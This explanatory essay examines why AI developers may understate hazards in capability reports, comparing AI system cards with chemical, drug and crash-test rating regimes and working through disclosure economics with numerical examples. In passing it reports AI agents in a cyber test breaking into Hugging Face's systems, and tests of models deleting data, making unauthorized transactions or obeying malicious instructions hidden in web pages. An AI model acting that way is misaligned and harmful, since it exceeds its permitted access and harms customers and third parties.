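# Why developers may understate hazard, and what makes their capability reports credible

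## What AI developers report about danger and how other industries classify it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They now commonly publish the results when they release a model. The same company usually runs the tests, decides which scores count as dangerous, writes the report and sells the product, and a bad result can delay the sale. Makers of chemicals, drugs and cars have faced similar conflicts of interest for decades, under rules that divide the work of testing and classifying in different ways. Economists have studied when firms in this position disclose bad news, when they avoid finding it, and how buyers respond. Some critics of the AI industry suspect instead that developers exaggerate danger because it makes their models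 look powerful.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is the harm a product can cause, however likely or unlikely that harm is. *Risk* combines the chance of harm in actual use with the severity of that harm. A full can of petrol is the same hazard in a locked shed as beside a bonfire, but the risk is much greater beside the bonfire. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, write that risk assessments should also show whether a risk crosses a threshold that demands action.

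A *dangerous capability* is an AI model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, which makes it a hazard in the sense above. Filters, user vetting and monitoring lower the risk without changing the capability. A developer can therefore mislead either by underrating what the model can do or by overrating the protections around it.

*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do, by giving it tools, letting it try repeatedly or training it further. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For example, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, so a tester who allowed only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure. An outsider who sees only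 a low score cannot tell how hard the developer tried.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, mostly as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice create a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict use and monitor it in real time. Each company writes its own scale. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards for a model at its "High" level, while Meta will not release a model it rates "High". NVIDIA scores models from one to five, and xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public tests.

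A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, capabilities and safeguards. It is mostly a *self-report*, a maker's statement about the hazard of its own product. Many system cards also include findings from *outside reviewers*, people or organizations independent of the developer who test the model or examine the developer's report.

### One test, from task to decision

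OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on September 3, 2026, gives enough detail to follow a capability test from start to finish. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI tests for laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that experienced scientists use when an experiment goes wrong, because it reasons that lacking this skill is a novice's main obstacle. It does not ask anyone to build a weapon.

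One of its four tests at this level consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI estimated that an expert who does better than four-fifths of other experts would score about 31%, and used that as its threshold. Astra scored 55.78%.

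| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

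By OpenAI's count, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and the company treated the model as High as a precaution, which meant applying High-level safeguards. One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous requests, and Astra refused many of the know-how questions, so its unadjusted score fell below the threshold. OpenAI then counted each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows, and the score rose to 90%. Without this adjustment, Astra would have passed only two thresholds. OpenAI chose the more cautious method, but another developer could have published the lower score, which was also accurate.

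For the next level up, Critical, OpenAI asks whether a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It ran four further tests, mostly of biological prediction, using provisional thresholds informed by outside experts' advice. Astra scored below all four thresholds. OpenAI adds that its tests give only a lower bound on capability, since other prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more.

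### Who reads the reports

Business customers use these reports to decide whether to buy a model and how far to trust it with their own systems. Some of the information they need is mundane. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the new safety checks would sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A company that plans to leave the model running overnight has to allow for these interruptions.

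Governments use the results of capability tests to judge whether a model needs new rules or defensive preparation. Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on such tests. They also find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers conduct the tests.

Investors want to know whether a danger rating will limit revenue or expose the company to lawsuits, and they rely partly on market analysts to judge this. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's note for the research firm Futurum, came out the day after the model's release. It reported the model's strong benchmark results alongside its Critical cyber rating and a decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

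Members of the wider public can use the reports to judge how far to trust a company and what to ask of their legislators, but they are the least able to check what they read.

### What a developer can lose by reporting danger

The most visible consequence for a developer that reports a serious hazard is delay. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the definition, and had put off parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. A delay of that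 length can matter in a fast market. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

The safeguards cost money. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and added a system that monitors for unauthorized actions whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

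Developers also lose sales, sometimes in the same line of business that the capability would have served. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI considers selling AI for cyber defense a critical source of revenue and has made it a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

The effects of regulation and liability are harder to estimate. A finding of danger can prompt legislators to act, and it can bring a model under closer scrutiny where disclosure laws such as the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 apply. Victims of AI harms can already sue under ordinary tort law, though Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how well that law will work, because harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices. A system card could help a plaintiff show that the developer knew what its model could do, but it could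 also help the developer show that it gave warning, so fear of lawsuits gives developers reasons both to disclose danger and to understate it.

Most of these burdens are almost certain and fall on the developer early. The harm from an understated hazard may never come, and if it does, much of it may fall on other people. Developers therefore have a motive to understate hazards, but they don't always act on it. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra its highest rating and accepted the delay.

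### How chemicals, drugs and cars are rated

The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS) provides common criteria for classifying chemicals by hazard, and common labels to match. UNITAR's *Classification and labelling in the GHS*, a course from the UN's training and research institute, uses formaldehyde as an example. A liquid counts as flammable if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapor can catch fire, is 93°C or less. A 37% formaldehyde solution has a flash point of 83°C, which puts it in category 4 for flammability (category 1 is always the worst). That alone would require the signal word "Warning". But formaldehyde is also in category 1B for causing cancer, which requires the stronger word "Danger", so the supplier must print that instead. The supplier must also print every hazard statement that the classification produces.

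A GHS label does not show the risk of a particular use, since its wording is the same for a factory with good ventilation and one with none. The criteria do not require new tests, so a company may classify a chemical from published data. The criteria for some hazards, such as acute toxicity, are clear enough for a company to apply without help, but those for others, such as cancer, require expert judgment. UNITAR teaches that two different classifications of the same chemical can both be correct.

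In the European Union, the CLP regulation, in force since 2009, turns the GHS into law. Annys (2025), in *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision*, describes two ways to classify a substance for labelling. For the substances of most concern, chiefly those that cause cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm or respiratory allergy, the EU sets a harmonized classification, which goes through a committee of the European Chemicals Agency and which every supplier must then use. For other hazards, the company classifies its own substance (*self-classification*) and notifies the agency, which lists the result in a public inventory. A separate regulation, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year, with data on its properties.

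The inventory held about 680,000 classifications in March 2025, or about 380,000 after the agency set aside entries that differed only in labeling. Under the revised rules that Annys presented, the agency is to publish the names of the notifying companies, unless they claim confidentiality. It is also to publish their reasons for departing from the most severe classification notified for the same substance, and it may flag entries it considers incomplete, incorrect or obsolete. Nobody could currently compile such a list for AI models, because each developer's "High" refers to a different scale.

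US prescription drugs go through a much stricter check. The manufacturer pays for the clinical trials and drafts the label, but it may not sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial data and approved the label's wording. The FDA can require a *boxed warning* for dangers that can lead to death or serious injury. This is the most prominent safety warning on the label, printed inside a black border near the top. The label is written mainly for doctors, and some drugs also come with a plain-language guide for patients. After approval, the manufacturer must pass on reports of side effects to the FDA. It may strengthen a warning before the FDA has ruled on the change, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order new safety wording.

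US carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the legal minimum standards, but outside organizations run the crash tests used for comparative ratings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration obtains cars much as a customer would and has laboratories crash them, for instance head-on into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. It uses the forces on the dummies to calculate a probability of injury, then converts that probability into a rating of one to five stars, which appears on the window sticker of a new car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, runs its own tests and rates cars from good to poor.

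| | Who tests | Who classifies | Who checks | What the buyer sees | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (GHS and EU rules) | Companies, or researchers whose published data they use | The company; EU bodies for the substances of most concern | National enforcement authorities; the EU agency can flag entries | Pictograms, a signal word and hazard statements | Workers and other users, also neighbors and the environment |
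| US prescription drugs | The manufacturer | The FDA, on the manufacturer's draft | The FDA, before and after approval | A label, with a boxed warning for the gravest dangers | Mainly the patient |
| US crash ratings | A government agency and an insurers' institute | The same two bodies | The same two bodies, since they do not rely on the maker's rating | Stars on the window sticker; the institute's published ratings | Mainly people in the car |
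| AI models | The developer, with some outside reviewers | The developer, on its own scale | Outside reviewers whom the developer admits; regulators in part, under recent laws | A system card and limits on access | For cyber and biological capabilities, mainly third parties |

AI stands out in the third and fourth columns. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that there was no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. European chemical law also leaves much classification to the maker, but the maker applies criteria that someone else wrote.

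### Why it matters who bears the harm

*Third-party harm* is harm that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. A crash rating mainly concerns the safety of the buyer and the buyer's passengers. Someone who learns that a car protects its driver badly has a selfish reason to choose another, which gives the carmaker a commercial reason to improve. Cars can also harm third parties, since a heavy car can protect its occupants while doing more damage to whoever it hits, and some programs, such as Europe's Euro NCAP, rate protection for pedestrians as well. Drugs are similar to cars because the patient who takes the pill suffers the side effect, although a doctor makes most of the choice. Chemicals are a mixed case. The formaldehyde in UNITAR's example can injure the worker who handles it, and it is also toxic to life in rivers.

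A model's cyber capability mainly threatens people other than its developer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for OpenAI's previous model, though neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier. Some of the successful attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Anyone who uses such software is exposed, even if they have never paid for an AI model. Such harm can also occur without a customer using a model. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running a cyber test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved.

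An honest warning about cyber capability may therefore do little to deter buyers. A company's security team might want the model more, because an AI that can find flaws in other people's software can also find them in the team's own. Bengio and colleagues treat third-party harm from AI as a typical market failure, in which a product's development cost does not reflect its total cost to society and companies have too little incentive to reduce the harm.

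System cards cover both kinds of harm. OpenAI also tested how often Astra deletes data, makes unauthorized transactions or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. These failures hurt the customer directly, so buyers have reason to avoid a model that is prone to them, much as they would avoid a car with a poor crash rating. For cyber and biological capabilities, the pressure has to come largely from governments, courts or the developer itself, so evidence about how car buyers respond to safety ratings is a weaker guide to ratings of those capabilities.

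## When firms reveal bad news and when they avoid learning it

A firm that learns something bad about its product would often rather keep quiet, but buyers can draw conclusions from silence. If they assume that a quiet firm is hiding something, a firm with a fairly safe product has a reason to speak up, and the firms that remain silent then look worse. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this pressure leads firms to disclose almost everything they know, even when no law requires it. Those conditions are demanding. One is that buyers know the firm has tested its product, which also affects whether firms choose to test at all.

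### Why silence can give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the number off the label but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes no number, buyers conclude the box is empty.

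The same reasoning works for hazards. Suppose a product's hazard, h, can be anything from 1 (mildest) to 5 (worst), with each level equally likely. Buyers suffer the harm themselves and will pay 100 − 10h, so a product with the mildest hazard sells for 90 and one with the worst sells for 50. Every firm knows its own level. (The numbers are illustrative.)

If no firm disclosed anything, buyers would expect the average hazard, 3, and pay 70. Firms at levels 1 and 2 could earn more by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know the silent firms are at level 3 or worse and pay those firms less.

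| Levels still silent | Their average hazard | Price a silent firm gets | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 70 | Level 1 (gets 90) and level 2 (gets 80) |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 60 | Level 3 (gets 70) |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 55 | Level 4 (gets 60) |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Nobody |

Economists call this *unraveling*. It does not have to happen in rounds, since buyers who think it through will offer a silent firm 50 from the start. The worst firm can stay silent, but buyers will still infer that it is the worst.

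Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has data about a product and may withhold some of it but may not falsify any. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that any missing information is as unfavorable as it could be. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom points out that such games can also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator.

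Unraveling depends on four assumptions. The first is that disclosure is free. If it cost 8 in the example, a firm at level 4 would net only 52 by disclosing, less than the 55 it gets by staying silent alongside level 5, so unraveling would stop one step early. The second is that buyers can verify what a firm discloses. In Grossman's examples, anyone can check the weight of a diamond after the sale, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The third is that buyers are skeptical. If they inferred nothing from silence and went on paying 70, firms at levels 4 and 5 would stay silent. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people are skeptical enough.

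The remaining assumption is that everyone knows the firm is informed. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom points out that this is a strong assumption, because it means the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Without that ability, a buyer cannot tell whether a firm is hiding a bad result or has no result to report.

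An AI developer's system card only partly meets these conditions. A developer can easily publish a score, but outsiders can seldom check how much effort went into eliciting it, and they do not know which other tests the developer ran. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result reported. A customer who reads only the summary of a long system card has reason to assume the same about the results the summary omits.

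### When some firms have not tested

Now suppose that only half of the firms have tested their products, and that buyers cannot tell which half. Take 100 firms. Fifty are untested, and their average hazard is 3. The other fifty have tested, with ten at each level. If the tested firms at levels 4 and 5 keep quiet, 70 firms are silent, and their average hazard is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 70 ≈ 3.43.

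Buyers therefore pay about 65.7 for a silent firm's product. A tested firm at level 3 discloses its result because it can then get 70. A firm at level 4 would get only 60 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does a firm at level 5, and together they withhold two-fifths of the test results. Buyers are rational and do lower their price for silent firms, but only from 70 to 65.7, because most silent firms are uninformed.

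Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a general model of this situation. Writing E(h) for the average hazard and E(h | N) for the hazard that buyers infer from non-disclosure, they show that the inference must satisfy

E(h | N) = q · E(h) + (1 − q) · E(h | h ≥ E(h | N)),

where q is the probability that a silent firm is untested. In the example q is 50/70, and the equation gives 5/7 × 3 + 2/7 × 4.5 ≈ 3.43. The larger q is, the more cover the untested firms provide for those with something to hide.

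An untested firm would like to prove that it is untested, because it would then get 70. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because a private auditor has no reliable way to establish what a firm doesn't know. They assume that the state has a better chance, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Without such powers, a law requiring firms to disclose what they know would be unenforceable.

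They also note that a firm may have a hunch about its product before it runs any test. If so, buyers should read a decision not to test as a bad sign. This probably applies to AI developers, who can compare a new model with its predecessors and try it out before any formal evaluation.

### What a firm gains by testing

The same numbers show how disclosure rules affect the decision to test. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests gets one of five equally likely results. It discloses a 90, 80 or 70, but hides a result of 4 or 5 and sells at 65.7. It gets about 74.3 on average, while a firm that doesn't test gets 65.7, so testing is worth about 8.6. A firm will test if the cost is lower than that. The half of firms that stay untested in the example must be those whose tests would cost more.

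Now suppose the law requires every firm to disclose any result it has. A silent firm must then be untested, so buyers pay it 70. A tested firm gets 90, 80, 70, 60 or 50, which also averages 70. Testing doesn't raise a firm's average revenue, so under this law a firm that cared only about revenue would not pay to test.

The 8.6 has two equal parts. A tested firm gains about 4.3 on average because it can hide bad results, and an untested firm loses about 4.3 because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result. Compulsory disclosure removes both the gain and the loss.

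The gain under voluntary disclosure also depends on how many other firms test.

| Share of firms that test | Tested firms that stay silent | Price a silent firm gets | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Levels 4 and 5 | 69.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | Levels 4 and 5 | 65.7 | 8.6 |
| 90% | Level 5 | 57.1 | 14.3 |
| 100% | Level 5 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

As testing becomes more common, buyers have less reason to excuse silence, and a firm loses more by staying untested. If every firm could test for less than 6, they would all do so, and unraveling would be complete again. This agrees with Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain in the working-paper version of their article that testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, so firms test and then disclose everything they find, even when disclosure is voluntary.

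Polinsky and Shavell also describe a 1994 article by Shavell in which testing is costly and firms with bad results keep quiet. Compulsory disclosure is always the better rule there, because the seller captures the product's whole value to the buyer and so already has the right incentive to test. The example above shows why less testing need not be a loss. Everyone buys the product whatever its hazard, so a test changes no decision. The 8.6 that a tested firm gains comes at the expense of untested firms, and the money it spends on testing is wasted from society's point of view.

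That conclusion depends on the information being useless. In practice, people can act on a warning by not buying a product or by using it more carefully, so a rule that stops firms from testing does real damage.

### Why compulsory disclosure need not end testing

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers differ in how much they value the product, the firm sets its price, and information changes what people buy. The firm therefore has some reason to test even when it must publish the result.

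Suppose a firm faces 100 potential buyers who value its product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each will pay up to that value minus the expected harm, 10h, and production costs nothing. If the firm's hazard is public, these prices maximize its profit.

| Hazard | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
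| 5 | 25 | 25 | 625 |

When disclosure is compulsory, buyers expect a hazard of 3 from an untested firm, so it earns 1,225. A tested firm earns 1,275 on average, a gain of 50. Price and sales rise together after good news, so good news raises profit by more than equally bad news lowers it. Polinsky and Shavell express this gain as the average profit across hazards minus the profit at the average hazard, and prove that it is always positive.

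The gain from testing under compulsory disclosure is still much smaller than under voluntary disclosure. If half the firms test and may hide bad results, testing is worth about 322 in this example, so compulsory disclosure removes more than four-fifths of the incentive to test. The remaining incentive is probably too weak. Polinsky and Shavell show that when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as it does here, the firm's gain under compulsory disclosure is exactly half of what the information would be worth to society if the product sold at cost. That social value is 100 in this example.

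Their main result is that either rule can be better for society, and the same numbers can illustrate both cases. Suppose a test costs each firm 60. Under compulsory disclosure no firm tests, since it would gain only 50. Under voluntary disclosure every firm tests, and unraveling forces them to disclose the results. At the prices firms actually charge, knowing the hazard is worth 75 per firm (50 to the firm and 25 to its buyers). This is more than the cost of the test, so the voluntary rule is better here.

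Suppose instead that half of the firms can test at a cost of 40 and the rest cannot test at all. The same firms then test under both rules. Compulsory disclosure is better by about 14 per firm, because buyers no longer mistake untested firms for firms that are hiding bad results.

Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that separates the two cases, so their model gives no general argument against mandatory disclosure. It does show that a regulator who counts only published results will miss the tests that firms decided not to run.

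### How liability changes the incentives

So far the buyer has borne all of the harm. Under *strict liability* the firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Buyers know they will receive full compensation, so they pay the same price whatever the hazard, and the firm has nothing to gain by hiding a bad result. It still has a reason to test, because knowing its future compensation bill helps it set a better price. In the example with 100 buyers, testing is again worth 50, now under both disclosure rules.

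The *negligence* rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, does not have this effect. In the model, firms take just enough care to escape liability, buyers bear the harm, and the choice between disclosure rules matters as much as before.

Grossman had described a private version of strict liability. A seller who cannot prove a product's quality can offer a warranty that fully covers the buyer's loss if the product breaks down. Buyers will suspect poor quality if a seller offers less. With full cover, they do not need to know the quality, just as buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model do not need to know the hazard under strict liability.

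Full compensation is a strong assumption. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) drops it because victims pay their own legal costs and often struggle to prove what caused their injury. Buyers then still care about safety, and in this model they can infer it from the price because a safe product and a dangerous one cost the firm different amounts to supply.

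If a firm bears little of the loss, a safer product costs it more, because safety costs money to build in. A firm with a safe product can then signal its safety by charging a high price, but it sells less than it would if buyers already knew the product was safe. The firm will sometimes signal through price even when disclosure would be better overall, because it ignores what buyers would gain from the extra sales. Compulsory disclosure may help in these cases.

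If the firm bears most of the loss, the safer product can be cheaper to supply because it leads to fewer claims. A low price then signals safety and increases sales. Disclosure would typically let the firm raise its price, so society does better without disclosure, even when it is free. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability depends on how much of the loss the firm pays. They also find that a small group of buyers who assume every product is safe raises the profits of both safe and unsafe firms and makes voluntary disclosure less likely.

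Liability can also fall short because a firm cannot pay for all the harm it does. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) analyzes a firm that must decide how long to study a risky product before launching or abandoning it, when its liability is capped below the social cost of an accident. Such a cap removes the firm's financial incentive to distinguish among the worst hazards. In the example, a firm that pays 10h but never more than 30 would pay the same for hazards of 3, 4 and 5. This could be a serious problem for AI, because a large cyberattack or an epidemic could cost far more than a developer can pay.

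### Requiring the test as well as the result

If compulsory disclosure makes firms avoid tests, the law can require the tests too. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could control testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose what they know. Disclosure would then no longer discourage testing, because firms would have no choice about whether to test.

They doubt that governments know enough to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and need not test whether the smoke is toxic. Manufacturers can therefore avoid learning about hazards that the required tests don't cover.

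The same difficulty is likely to be worse for AI, though this goes beyond what Polinsky and Shavell discuss. A 150-pound rider puts the same load on the brakes in any laboratory, but the result of a capability test depends on the tester's choices about elicitation and scoring. For example, OpenAI's treatment of refusals put GPT-6 Astra over one of the company's biology thresholds. A law that required "a biology test" would leave all of these choices to the developer, while one that fixed them in detail could soon be out of date and would still miss any dangerous capability that nobody had thought to list.

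Sellers who can choose their own tests will do so with the result in mind. The article *Test Design* concludes that when sellers decide both what to test and what to disclose, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It adds that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks resemble pass/fail tests, but each developer sets its own standard.

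Still, even a crude required test would be useful because it would reduce the number of developers who can plausibly say they have no result. In Polinsky and Shavell's equation, that lowers q and makes silence worse for a developer.

### When the harm falls on other people

In the models of Grossman, Milgrom, and Polinsky and Shavell, the party deciding whether to buy also cares about the product's quality. Extending their reasoning to third-party harm changes the result considerably.

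Suppose the hazard has the same five levels, but all of the harm falls on people who do not buy the product. A buyer who cares only about their own interests pays 100 whether the firm discloses level 1, discloses level 5 or stays silent. The firm at level 1 gains nothing by announcing how safe its product is, so unraveling never begins, even if disclosure is free, every claim is verifiable and all buyers are rational. More skeptical buyers would not change this, because skepticism pushes firms to disclose only when buyers would pay less for a dangerous product.

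Testing is also worth nothing to the firm under either disclosure rule. This weakens the objection that compulsory disclosure discourages tests, since voluntary disclosure gives no market incentive to test either. But compulsory disclosure can still discourage tests if a bad result has consequences. Suppose a firm known to be at level 4 or 5 must spend 40 on delays and safeguards. Under compulsory disclosure, a test has a two-in-five chance of costing the firm 40, an average loss of 16 on top of the price of the test, so the firm would prefer not to learn its level.

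Several AI developers run many tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI ran eight biology tests on Astra alone. If the account above were complete, developers would run hardly any unless someone made them, so other motives must be involved. Some customers may care about harm to others, or fear being sued themselves. Developers may worry about liability, or about laws that would follow a disaster, and some of the people who run the tests presumably want to prevent one. These motives may be strong, but they vary between companies and can change with competition, whereas a car buyer's interest in surviving a crash is fairly constant.

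When a product can harm third parties, information about its hazards is also valuable to people outside the market. A software company that learns of a new cyber capability can fix flaws in its own software before attackers find them. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar case in their closing remarks, in which buyers can take precautions. A firm under strict liability then wants to disclose even bad news, because careful customers cost it less. The same could hold for a developer fully liable to outsiders, since every flaw someone repaired would reduce the damages it might owe. Without such liability, the developer would bear the commercial cost of a warning while others received most of the benefit.

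### When the hazard is also a selling point

For some AI capabilities, the price may rise with the hazard. Cyber skills can attract security teams, for example, and a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments could help a vaccine laboratory. A high score is then good news to customers but bad news to regulators. This extends the theory further, and a new set of illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the regulator.

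Suppose customers pay 50 + 10h for a model at level h, so the weakest and safest model sells for 60 and the most capable and dangerous sells for 100. Everyone knows that every developer has tested its model. Without regulation, unraveling runs in the opposite direction. The developer at level 5 discloses first, because customers would pay only the average price of 80 if it stayed silent. Disclosure then continues down the levels until only the developer with the weakest model is silent.

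Now add the cost of delay and safeguards for a developer that discloses level 4 or 5.

| Capability and hazard | Price if disclosed | Net of a regulatory cost of 10 | Net of a regulatory cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

With a cost of 10, the level 5 developer still earns 90 by disclosing, which beats the 80 that customers pay when everyone is silent, and the rest follow as before. With a cost of 40, no developer can earn more than 80 by disclosing. The most dangerous models stay hidden because disclosure would trigger the safeguards, and the weakest stay hidden because customers would pay less for them. Unraveling fails completely even though everyone in the market knows that every developer has tested its model.

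This outcome assumes that the regulator acts only on what developers disclose. Suppose the regulator is as skeptical as Milgrom's buyer and imposes the cost of 40 on any developer that stays silent. A silent developer then earns at most 80 − 40 = 40, and every developer does better by disclosing its results, so they all do. A skeptical regulator can therefore replace the skeptical buyers that are missing when harm falls on third parties, if it has the legal power to treat a missing result as a bad one.

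It also appears from the numbers that whether a developer is tempted to exaggerate or understate its model's capability depends on the audience. A developer would like to tell customers that its model is highly capable and tell regulators that it falls below the threshold. Both groups read the same public report, which limits how far the developer can exaggerate or understate. If nobody could check the report and regulators were weak, the developer would be tempted to exaggerate, unless customers insisted on some costly proof.

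A developer may withhold a safety warning because its rivals would read it too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, which reduces the chance of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory may be ahead, and the competitor may speed up in response. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if that happens, so it withholds the evidence more often.

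In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of the advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard publish a warning, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. These percentages follow from values Ding chose and are not estimates of how real laboratories behave. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because it means the laboratories furthest ahead are the most likely to withhold a warning.

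Ding also finds that a laboratory that publishes a warning without outside reward must expect the warning to reduce the overall risk of an accident, since it would otherwise not accept the drawbacks of publishing. This is reassuring only if the laboratory shares in the harm from an accident. A laboratory that bears only a small part of the loss will warn too seldom, and a modest reward for reporting can reduce the risk. A large reward can increase the risk, because rivals then speed up after more of the warnings.

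A confidential route to defenders works better in the illustration. When Ding adds one that reaches somewhat fewer defenders than a public warning, about 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others report their findings. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. About a third of the advanced laboratories' reports go through the confidential route, so customers and the wider public don't see them. Even so, the share of advanced laboratories that warn publicly rises slightly, from 18% to about 21%, and more hazards reach someone who can act on them.

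## Experiments on how people read silence and on when auditors report honestly

Unraveling depends on buyers assuming the worst when a firm stays silent, and economists have tested in the laboratory whether they do. Most people lower their estimate of a silent seller, but usually by too little, so sellers with the worst results do better by hiding them. Nobody in these experiments can lie, but in real markets someone has to check that published figures are true, and firms often choose and pay their own auditors. A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much false reporting this arrangement produced and how much less there was when researchers changed the arrangement.

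### A game with one secret number

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) reduced disclosure to a game for two people at separate computers. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and must either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver knows the odds and the rules, and so can tell from a blank screen that the sender chose silence. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half.

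If s is the secret number and g the guess, the players earn:

receiver's points = 110 − 20 × |s − g|^1.4

sender's points = 110 − 20 × (5 − g)^1.4

The receiver wanted to guess accurately, while the sender wanted a high guess whatever the truth was. Participants earned about a dollar for every 200 points.

| Receiver's guess | Sender earns | Receiver earns if the number is 1 | Receiver earns if the number is 2 |
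|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −29 | 110 | 90 |
| 2 | 17 | 90 | 110 |
| 3 | 57 | 57 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 17 | 57 |
| 5 | 110 | −29 | 17 |

The sender resembles a firm that knows how safe its product is. High numbers are good here, unlike on the earlier hazard scale, where 5 was the worst. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would report every number from 2 up, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent.

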